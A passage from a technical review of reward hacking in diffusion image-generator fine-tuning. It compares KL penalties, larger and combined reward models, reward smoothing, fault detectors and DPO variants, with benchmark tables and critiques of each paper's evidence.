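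The third change favours variety. GARDO uses DINOv3, a pretrained image network, to turn each of the 24 images in a group into an embedding, then measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour. It multiplies the image's advantage by that distance only if the advantage is positive, so images with low rewards don't benefit from being unusual. If two images both have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.4 and 0.1, the first gets four times the weight of the second.

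He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps:

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
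| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept the images about as good and as varied as before, but GenEval reached only 0.81. Removing the division by the standard deviation recovered little of the lost HPSv3 on its own, so it can't explain the good quality. GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of the damage. The diversity weighting contributed a good deal, raising HPSv3 by 0.66 and diversity by almost 5 points. The results don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the resets.

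Of the scores that played no part in GARDO's training, HPSv3 and PickScore still ended slightly below the untrained model's values (9.70 for HPSv3), while the CLIP score rose from 28.2 to 29.4. If HPSv3 were the true reward, GARDO would have made the generator worse. The aesthetic score and ImageReward also rose, but they are weak evidence of general quality because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise.

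The diversity figure is also biased towards GARDO, because it comes from the same network that GARDO uses to reward variety. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tests on the same generator, GARDO reduced the DreamSim distance between images by about a third. They used a different reward and were testing a rival method, but the result makes it doubtful that GARDO generally increases variety.

On the text task, GARDO kept HPSv3 at 9.75 after 600 steps, with text accuracy at 0.92. By 1,400 steps, accuracy had risen to 0.96 and HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51. The drop is small, but reward hacking might return with longer training.

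### Does a penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly changes how soon reward hacking appears. A run with the penalty takes longer to reach a given reward, but they report that its images at that reward show much the same faults as those from a run without it.

This observation came from developing a reinforcement learning method with a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished image. The critic is built from a copy of the diffusion model, so it can take the noisy compressed image directly as input. After a short warm-up that trains only the critic, each denoising step gets credit based on how the final reward compares with the critic's prediction at that step. The method makes training more efficient, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it reached a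 GenEval score of 0.976, against 0.962 for GRPO. But it also made reward hacking easy to see. Training on GenEval alone produced the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds, and training on preference scores led to recurring colours and templates.

Their claim about KL is hard to check because it comes without scores, win rates or a value of β. *Flow-GRPO* reports evidence against it. Two runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both reached 0.95 on GenEval, one with a KL penalty and one without. Without the penalty, the image-quality measure DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA ended at 4.01 and ImageReward at 1.03, though training took longer. The paper concludes that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, but it also reports occasional reward hacking on certain prompts even with the penalty.

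He and colleagues found evidence for both sides. They trained the same model on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a method that adjusts the predicted velocity without calculating step probabilities.

| Training with DiffusionNFT | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
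| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the penalised run gained on GenEval and lost on both quality scores, as Liang and colleagues would expect. But at a GenEval score of 0.90, its HPSv3 was still above the untrained model's, while the unpenalised run's was far below it at a GenEval score of 0.94. The small gap in GenEval probably doesn't explain the large gap in HPSv3. Diversity collapsed in both runs, so the penalty preserved quality much better than diversity.

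Smaller tests also show some benefit from a penalty. *Flow-DPPO (2026)* trained FLUX2-klein on several rewards and found that a penalty with β = 0.001 reduced reward hacking early in training without lowering any final reward. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation (2026)*, a penalty whose strength adapts during training reduced the number of plain white backgrounds while rewards stayed high, though the evidence is mainly sample images.

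The theory suggests that the answer depends on the kind of error. The optimum of the KL objective is closer to the reference model than any other generator with the same average proxy reward, because a closer one would score higher on the objective. An unpenalised run may reach the same reward but move further from the reference model, changing things that the reward doesn't measure. For example, GenEval gives a correct image the same score whether its background is sharp or blurred, so a penalty can keep the background sharp without lowering the reward, which fits the Flow-GRPO result.

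When a fault in the images raises the proxy reward, a penalty can help only by limiting how high the reward rises. In the earlier example, the proxy reward scored plain, good and flawed images 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A generator that made only good images would average 1, so any generator that averages more than 1 must make some flawed ones, whatever its β. Learned preference scores probably contain many errors of this kind. In Flow-GRPO's experiments with PickScore, the penalty prevented a collapse in variety but hardly changed the quality measures at nearly equal reward.

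This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Liang and colleagues report similar hacking with rule-based rewards too. Their setup may explain part of it. They generated images without classifier-free guidance, and without it Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a GenEval score of only 0.20, compared with 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point protects less when that starting point is weaker. The published GenEval results support the view that a well-chosen penalty prevents much of the damage, but there is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for learned preference scores.

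Liang and colleagues prefer to train on several rewards together, so that a shortcut that raises one reward can lower another. Their critic has a separate output for each reward because the rewards use different scales. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GenEval was 0.499 with separate outputs and 0.424 with a single shared output. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they combined the CLIP score, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights. Their method scored higher than GRPO with the same rewards on GenEval (0.924 against 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 against 0.339).

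In their samples, adding HPS to GenEval restored the missing backgrounds. However, they measured the result only with the three rewards used in training, and those scores can't show whether hacking declined. They also say that using several rewards delays hacking without eliminating it, and they recommend early stopping as a safeguard. So by their account, this alternative to KL has the same limitation as KL.

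### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would compare images at equal proxy reward. Researchers would train one generator from the same starting point with several values of β, including zero, and repeat each run with different random seeds. They would save versions throughout training and match them by their proxy reward on new prompts. For about 1,000 prompts at each reward level, raters would then choose between images from penalised and unpenalised versions without knowing which run had made each image.

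If the KL penalty only delays hacking, raters should choose the penalised version about half the time at every reward level. If it prevents hacking, they should choose it more than half the time, and increasingly often as the reward rises. The experiment would need at least one rule-based reward and one learned preference score, since the theory predicts that the penalty helps more with rule-based rewards. Including early-stopped and LoRA-scaled versions at the same reward would show whether the penalty does anything that these methods can't do with less compute. The researchers would also have to train the penalised runs until their rewards levelled off, because a run that stopped at 0.81 when its training budget ran out might still have begun to hack later.

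## Making the reward harder to exploit

Penalizing distance from the original model limits the damage from a flawed proxy reward but leaves the reward unchanged. The opposite view is that developers should fix the reward instead. A reward with fewer errors would also reduce the need for a strong penalty, and strong penalties slow real improvements.

Researchers have tried larger reward models, combinations of several rewards, smoother rewards and explicit checks for particular faults. Testing any of these fairly requires judgements that were not used in training, preferably from people.

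### Larger reward models

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built five reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and used each to train ByteDance's generator Seedream 3.0 and the open model FLUX.1-dev.

Each reward model is a vision-language model that receives the prompt, two images (one new and one a reference) and written criteria, such as whether the objects and style match the prompt. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" when asked whether the second image is better than the first. To find good references, the generator makes up to 16 images for the prompt before preference training, and the reward model compares them in pairs. ReFL then trains the generator to make images that beat these references.

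Human evaluators checked whether images from the trained generators showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The last two columns give the resulting scores out of 100.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on public datasets | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
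| 4 billion | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data (the public datasets) predicts a generator's results better than its accuracy on held-out pairs, but the relationship is weak. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models are equally accurate on the public datasets, yet Seedream scored 2.1 points higher with the larger one. The 26-billion-parameter model is 9 points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one, but FLUX.1-dev gained only 0.6 points from it.

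The human scores are good evidence that training with larger reward models makes a generator follow prompts better. They provide little evidence about reward hacking, because the evaluators checked the content of the images and not their appearance. A generator could score higher on this test while its images became garish.

To test for reward hacking, the researchers measured the spread of the rewards over each 1,000 training steps. Late in training, the spread almost vanished with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but stayed wide with the 26-billion-parameter model. They reason that a generator that has found a loophole produces uniform, high-scoring images, so a wide spread shows that it is still exploring. They therefore claim to have proved that their large reward models resist hacking.

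The spread of a generator's rewards doesn't reliably show whether it is exploiting errors in the reward. A generator that had learned to make a good image every time would get uniformly high rewards, and one that exploited an error on half its prompts could get widely spread ones. Because the rewards come from many prompts, they could also vary widely even if the generator always made the same image for a given prompt.

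The reward is also a probability, so its standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), where m is its mean. This limit is 0.50 at a mean of 0.5, 0.22 at 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.99, so it falls as the generator beats its references more reliably, whether or not the generator is hacking. If a larger reward model simply gives lower rewards on average, those rewards have more room to vary.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread of several rewards for one prompt in a run where human experts saw reward hacking begin at step 200. Between steps 100 and 200, the standard deviation of the CLIP score fell only from 0.043 to 0.042, and those of two other rewards changed just as little. All three had clearly fallen by step 300. This evidence comes from one prompt and different rewards, but it suggests that a shrinking spread is at best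 a late warning of hacking.

### Several rewards at once

Developers who train on several rewards usually use a weighted sum, hoping that each reward will offset the others' errors. Averaging K rewards with equally large errors multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K), where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. Averaging four rewards therefore halves the standard deviation if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only about 16 per cent if the correlation is 0.6.

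Adding rewards together also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Suppose an image scores 0.8 for beauty and 0.8 for matching the prompt, while an oversaturated one scores 1.5 and 0.3. With equal weights, the second wins by 1.8 to 1.6, although it matches the prompt much less well. Different weights change how much beauty is needed to offset a poor match, but they don't prevent the offset. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that using several rewards delays hacking without eliminating it.

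Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to using the same target for every prompt. Some methods minimise C minus a weighted sum of rewards, where the constant C is the highest reachable reward. But prompts differ in how high a good image can score. If the best image of a grey wall scores 0.7 without exploiting the reward, and C is 1, training keeps pushing the score past 0.7, where it can rise only through exploits. This can happen, but the cause is that the weighted sum has no stopping point for any prompt. C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

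Before training, their method generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them with four reward models (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP). One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. For example, images scoring (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) on two rewards can both be on the frontier, but one scoring (0.5, 0.4) can't be, because both dominate it.

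During training, the method compares the scores of new images with the frontier for the same prompt. It uses optimal transport to match the dominated images to frontier points with the smallest total squared distance between scores. That distance is the loss, and its gradient flows back through the reward models to the generator, as in DRaFT. An image's target is therefore a combination of scores that the original generator has reached on that prompt.

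The frontier can still contain a hacked image, because the image with the highest score on any one reward is always on it, barring ties, however badly it scores on the others. Ba and colleagues therefore add a monitor. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with examples of the damage typical of each reward. If it finds any, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The monitor dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. At step 800, with only ICT and HP left, training switched to new targets taken from the better images in each current batch, so the generator could move past the original frontier.

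On prompts from real users, ten annotators preferred the method's images to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo's 76 per cent of the time, and to those of a model trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards 80 per cent of the time. PickScore, which neither training run used, rose from 22.74 to 22.82 with the method and fell to 22.68 with the weighted sum.

It is less clear that the frontier caused the improvement. The win rate against a generator trained on HP alone was only 61 per cent. All the published win rates are exact multiples of 1/93, so each may be based on about 93 comparisons, with a margin of error near 10 points. Every weighted-sum run also kept HPS and CLIP to the end. A weighted sum of ICT and HP alone would have shown whether the gain came from the frontier or from dropping two poor rewards. The ranking of the rewards also needs an independent check, because the same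 team developed ICT, HP and one of the two datasets on which those two rewards were most accurate.

### Smoother rewards

A reward model can be accurate on average and still have narrow peaks, where a tiny change in the image raises the score sharply. Adversarial examples exploit such peaks in classifiers. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, CVPR 2026) argues that reward hacking works the same way in methods that backpropagate through the reward. Retraining the reward model to resist small changes would take more labels and a larger network, so Kim and Sim instead smooth the score that the generator receives.

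The smoothed reward of an image x is the lowest score within a small distance ρ of it. The method estimates this by moving the image a short way against the gradient and scoring it there:

r_smooth(x) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

For small ρ, the second approximation shows that smoothing penalizes steepness in the reward. If ρ is 0.01, an image that scores 2.0 where the slope is 10 drops to 1.9, while one that scores 2.2 where the slope is 50 drops to 1.7, so the first image now ranks higher. The method applies the same idea to the generator's weights. It shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the update at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights.

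To test the link between steepness and hacking, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured steepness throughout training. Steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift during training will be correlated.

The comparison of trained generators is more informative. All of them were trained with HPSv2 as the reward, so PickScore and ImageReward are measures that were not used in training. AlignProp and DRTune are reward-gradient methods related to DRaFT and ReFL.

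| Generator and method | PickScore: untrained | Ordinary | Smoothed | ImageReward: untrained | Ordinary | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, AlignProp | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 20.55 | 21.96 | 22.13 | −0.07 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, DRTune | 22.56 | 22.78 | 22.94 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| SD 3, DRTune | 22.40 | 22.33 | 22.41 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

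Smoothing improved both outside measures in every row. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, it only brought PickScore back to where it was before training.

Smoothing also raised HPSv2.1, a version of the trained reward. With AlignProp, the model scored 23.6 before training, 24.9 after ordinary training and 32.0 after training with smoothing. Ordinary AlignProp therefore learned very little, and much of the large gain from smoothing in the table may come from more effective training rather than less hacking. Ordinary ReFL scored higher than smoothed AlignProp on all three measures. Smoothing clearly helps optimisation, but showing how much it reduces hacking would require a comparison at equal HPSv2.1.

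Seventeen people also judged images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and chose the smoothed version 57 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the generator, the method and the question. Kim and Sim say this study is too small to be conclusive.

Smoothing can remove only narrow errors. If a reward model overrates glossy pictures in general, every image near a glossy picture is glossy too, so the lowest score in the neighbourhood is about as inflated as the rest. The same applies to the racial bias in HPS and ImageReward. Narrow errors also don't explain the mislabelled turtles from DDPO well, because writing a false caption across a picture is a large, visible change.

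### Explicit checks

The reward needs a specific check for broad errors. For FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues combined a learned preference score with written questions about each image.

The preference score comes from the Arena reward model, which is based on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B, with an added layer that outputs one number. The team removed votes from careless users, then trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss in a single pass over the roughly 5 million Arena votes. They slightly altered each training image's colours and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such details.

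A second score measures how much of the content required by the prompt appears in the image. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt. The questions are arranged in a tree, so if the answer to "Are there skulls in the image?" is no, the question of whether the skulls are tiny also counts as no. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers.

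A generator can exploit this score too, by making required things too obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on preference and required content also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A third score therefore covers unwanted content, with questions such as whether the background is plain and whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt did not request. Extra objects are welcome in some pictures, so the score applies only to the roughly 3,100 of the 10,000 prompts that a language model classed as strict. Applying it to every prompt removed harmless background detail. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the language model's classification 89.5 per cent of the time.

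The researchers trained FLUX.2 [dev] on these three scores and examined 205 failures of the best version. Two faults recurred: unrequested, garbled text, and photographic realism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each fault, again using a question to Qwen3.6-27B. The realism detector compares the new image with one that the original FLUX.2 [dev] made for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from a single image.

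A detector can only take reward away. If z is the preference score after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and v is 1 when a relevant detector finds its fault and 0 otherwise, the safeguarded score is

z − v · max(z, 0)

The veto caps an image's score at 0 if it fails the check, and passing adds nothing. An image with garbled text and a score of 1.5 therefore drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.5 is unchanged. Adding a point for every image that passes gives the generator another score to exploit, and this method did much worse, with a win rate over the untrained generator of 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the veto.

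Finally, the team averaged the weight changes from the run with detectors and the run without. The table shows each version's percentage win rate over the untrained FLUX.2 [dev] on 1,000 prompts, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

| Training reward | Arena reward model, judged by Gemini | Arena reward model, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
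|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Plus required content | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Plus unwanted content, all prompts | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Plus unwanted content, strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Plus detectors | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Checking for required content gave the largest and most consistent gain over using the preference score alone. Checking required content without a preference score reached only 37 per cent, so both scores are needed. The detectors brought no overall improvement, and most of the later gain came from averaging two different generators. The researchers also used these same prompts to pick the best of five saved versions of each run, which slightly inflates all the figures. On 791 other prompts, the averaged generator won 60.1 per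 cent of the time.

The win rate rose with the number of preference votes used to train the reward model, from 53.7 per cent with about 10,000 votes to 60.7 with about 100,000, 61.1 with about 500,000 and 64.2 with the full set.

The human results follow the same pattern. FLUX.2 [dev] gained 69 points in blind votes on the Arena site, about 57 of them with the three scores alone. The other 12 came with the detectors and averaging, but that gain is within the margin of error of 13, so the votes confirm the value of the three scores but not of the detectors. Ideogram 4 showed no clear hacking after the first stage and received no detectors. Training did damage its text rendering until the team added a separate reward for it.

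The recipe still leaves ways to exploit the reward. The total is an equally weighted sum, so a high preference score can offset missing content unless a detector fires. The preference score and the checklist answers both come from Qwen3.6-27B, so they may miss the same flaws. The team also kept a small KL penalty and chose among saved versions of the model, which is a form of early stopping. Their results come from one random seed and don't show that a better reward makes these limits unnecessary.

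### The next hack

Detectors written for faults that people have already noticed don't cover new ones. The detectors for garbled text and photographic realism do nothing about duplicated limbs or a new house style, and ArtifactReward has the same limitation. Blocking one exploit may even make others more likely, because optimisation then favours those that still raise the reward. Training FLUX.2 [dev] with detectors did not reduce the number of prompts on which it clearly lost to the original model, which was 234 with detectors and 204 without. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, though some of the 142 new losses are probably due to chance differences between the two runs.

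Most of the protection doesn't depend on having seen a hack. The questions about required and unwanted content come from the prompt, before training starts, and the general question about unrequested objects can catch additions that nobody predicted. Developers can add detectors for the remaining hacks as they find them, much as they patch security flaws in software. A detector can veto an image but never rewards one for passing, so adding more detectors doesn't create new targets for the model to optimize. However, a detector that fires wrongly will suppress good images.

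This reply works only if new faults become rarer with each round and people can see them when they look. Ban and colleagues did one audit and one retraining, which isn't enough to show whether new exploits eventually stop appearing. Repeating the cycle several times and having people count the new kinds of fault after each round would test this directly.

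## Whether training without a reward model avoids the problem

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the mathematics shows that it is still vulnerable to reward hacking. The argument for immunity is that hacking exploits errors in a reward model, and DPO has no reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists exploitable flaws in reward models among the reasons for using DPO. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO a more stable alternative to methods that suffer from over-optimisation. Neither work claims that DPO is immune.

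### The reward inside the loss

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal generator, rearranged to express an image's reward as β times a log-ratio of probabilities plus a constant for the prompt. With the generator being trained, p, in place of the optimal one, the first part becomes the implicit reward:

r_imp(c, x) = β · log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c))

The constant cancels within each pair, so the loss is

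−log σ(r_imp(c, A) − r_imp(c, B))

This is the loss for training an ordinary reward model, except that the score comes from comparing the generator with its frozen copy. DPO therefore fits a reward to a finite set of votes, and that reward can be wrong. The generator is always the exact optimum for its implicit reward, because p = p_ref · exp(r_imp/β). Any error in the implicit reward is therefore already an error in how often the generator makes an image.

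A developer can't use the implicit reward to detect the damage. Its average over the trained generator's own images is β · KL(p ‖ p_ref), which is positive whenever training has changed the model. Its average over the reference model's images is −β · KL(p_ref ‖ p), which is then negative. The trained generator therefore always scores higher than the reference model, even if people like its images less.

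β also restrains DPO less than it restrains reinforcement learning. If a pair has only one vote, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and never reaches zero. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, note that the implicit reward has no bound in either direction, which makes overfitting easy.

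The original argument is partly right. When DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, it never scores new images, so it doesn't search for images whose scores are too high. But for the same reason, nothing in training checks the images the generator is learning to make.

### Making the loss computable

The probability of a finished image is a sum over every denoising path that could end in it, which nobody can compute. Diffusion-DPO takes four steps to replace it with something computable, and each step has a drawback.

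It begins by comparing whole paths instead of finished images. A path's probability is a product of step probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over the T denoising steps:

log(p(path) / p_ref(path)) = Σ log(p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c))

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) explains that this replaces the KL divergence between finished images with an upper bound, the divergence between paths. Like Flow-GRPO's penalty, this bound also counts harmless changes to the path.

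The sum is still inside −log σ, so each update would need all T steps. Because −log σ is convex, the average of the single-step losses is at least as large as the loss at the average margin, by Jensen's inequality. Diffusion-DPO minimises this upper bound, which needs only one random step per pair. Suppose a path has two steps, with margins of 3 and −1 in favour of the preferred image. The loss at the average margin is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68. Training therefore pushes every step to separate the two images, including steps that did not affect the rater's choice.

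The noisy images at each step should come from the trained model's own path to the finished image. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) points out that sampling such a path is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), which is about control rather than images, justifies the same substitution provided that the model has converged on its original data and that training keeps it close to where it started. The approximation is therefore less reliable the more preference training changes the model. D3PO, a related method, avoids the substitution by taking noisy images from the model's own denoising.

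Finally, the step probabilities become squared denoising errors. This gives the Diffusion-DPO loss shown earlier, with β multiplied by T and by a weight ωₜ.

The weight ωₜ should vary with the noise level, but *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes that developers often set it to a constant. The denoising error is guaranteed to give a bound on the image's probability with the proper weights, but not with a constant weight. Even with the proper weights, a lower error can mean that the image has become more probable, or only that the model's path to it has become more like the artificial noising path.

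Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting implicit reward predicts human choices at different denoising steps, using 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and a model trained with their own variant of Diffusion-DPO. The reward was least accurate at the early, noisy steps, which determine the composition, so some parts of an image's implicit reward are less reliable than others. Approximate probabilities aren't specific to DPO. *V-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar surrogate in online reinforcement learning, which trains on new images from the current generator.

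### Pairs from other models

A preference pair shows which of two images is better, but both may be worse than what the generator already makes. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an older and a newer generator on the same Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs and compared several methods on one set of prompts. PickScore values are multiplied by 100.

| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | ImageReward |
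|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 0.33 | 22.93 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 21.74 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 1.03 |

Training on the preferred images alone improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 a lot but made SDXL, the newer model, worse on both scores. Diffusion-DPO did better on SDXL, presumably because it learns from the difference between two images and not only from the better one. Even so, it did not raise SDXL's PickScore, which comes from a model that was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic votes.

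Developers can avoid this problem at the start of training by making the pairs with the generator they want to improve. Alibaba's developers did this for Qwen-Image, generating several images per prompt from different seeds and having annotators pick the best and worst (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). But such pairs go out of date as training changes the generator.

Hong, Paul and colleagues studied a more general form of the problem, which they call reference mismatch. This is the divergence between the distribution of the preference data and that of the reference model. They measured it for five tasks by using a pretrained image network to compare SDXL's images with the training images. The mismatch was smallest for ordinary preference training and largest for personalisation, which teaches a model a specific object from a few photographs.

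They trace the harm to an assumption that DPO's pairs come from the optimal generator. The derivation of DPO doesn't need that assumption, because the reward formula holds for any image that the reference model can produce. The source of the pairs wouldn't matter if there were unlimited votes on every kind of image, but when votes are limited, training on pairs unlike the generator's own images leaves its behaviour on its own images largely undetermined. Lowering β lets the generator move further from the reference model, but Hong, Paul and colleagues warn that it also weakens the pressure to keep the preferred images probable, which reduces quality.

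Their method, MaPO (margin-aware preference optimisation), removes the reference model. If L_A and L_B are the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images, its loss is

L_A − (1/β) · log σ(φ(L_A) − φ(L_B)), with φ(L) = (L / (exp(L) − 1))^β

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred image. In the second, φ converts denoising error into a score between 0 and 1, with lower errors giving higher scores. The gap between two scores therefore can't exceed 1, so training gains little from making the rejected image ever less likely.

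For three of the tasks, the team built pairs with FLUX.1-schnell and trained SDXL on them. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch. It was smallest for cultural representation, larger for safe generation, and largest for learning a cartoon style. The judges were two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o, which had also filtered the training pairs, so human raters need to confirm the size of the lead. On ordinary preference pairs, Fu and colleagues found no clear advantage for MaPO over Diffusion-DPO, as expected when the mismatch is small. MaPO also depends on the quality of the preferred images, because the first term of its loss is the same fine-tuning that made SDXL worse.

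Kang and colleagues kept the reference model but regularly replaced it with the current generator. When they did this without a limit, the result resembled over-optimisation, as the implicit reward margin kept growing while the denoising errors exploded and the images deteriorated. So even without a separate reward model, they had to limit how far the reference moved, and they froze it once it reached a set distance from the original model. With this limit, and extra training on early steps, their version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Diffusion-DPO's in 67 to 70 per cent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores.

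### When the preferred image also becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. It falls if the preferred image becomes more probable, but also if both images become less probable and the rejected one's probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies this fall in the preferred output's probability in language models and calls it "likelihood displacement". *ACPO* (2026) reports that when a vision-language model that writes answers was trained with DPO, the implicit reward ended near +2 for chosen answers and −25 for rejected ones, so almost the whole margin came from making rejected answers less probable.

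Fu and colleagues found the equivalent in Stable Diffusion 1.5. During 2,000 steps of Diffusion-DPO, the gap between the denoising errors widened as intended, but the error rose for both images. They explain this with the gradients g_A and g_B of the two errors. A step of size η that lowers A's error and raises B's changes A's error by about

−η(‖g_A‖² − g_A · g_B)

If the gradients point in similar directions and B's is larger, A's error rises. For example, suppose A's gradient has length 1 and B's has length 2, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. A's error then rises by 0.6η and B's by 2.4η, so the margin improves by 1.8η even though the model gets worse at both images. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the two outputs as an important cause of this problem in language models, and two images for the same prompt are often similar.

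Their safeguard multiplies B's gradient by

λ = (1 − μ) · ‖g_A‖² / (g_A · g_B)

and keeps λ between 0 and 1. If the gradients don't conflict, λ is 1. To save computation, the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, and the margin μ allows for the resulting inaccuracy. The safeguard added about one second to a training step of 183 seconds.

The table above suggests that the safeguarded version may have succeeded for a different reason on each model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, μ was 0.9, which in the example would reduce B's weight from 1 to about 0.06. Training on such pairs is almost the same as plain fine-tuning on the preferred image, and the scores were close to those of plain fine-tuning. On SDXL, where fine-tuning made the model worse, the safeguarded version beat fine-tuning and, by a small margin, Diffusion-DPO.

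In longer runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO's PickScore and HPSv2 scores rose early and then levelled off or fell, and its images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. The safeguarded run kept its gains. The Diffusion-DPO pattern looks much like over-optimisation of an explicit reward, but there are no human ratings to confirm this.

A fall in the preferred image's probability is not always harmful. If that image came from an older generator, a newer one may improve by producing it less often. The harm depends on which images become more probable instead, and the pairs don't determine that. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates the danger with a toy model of points on two semicircles, where every point on the right semicircle is preferred to every point on the left one. DPO and two of its variants moved many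 points off the curve, to places that no pair had covered.

### Light training and guidance

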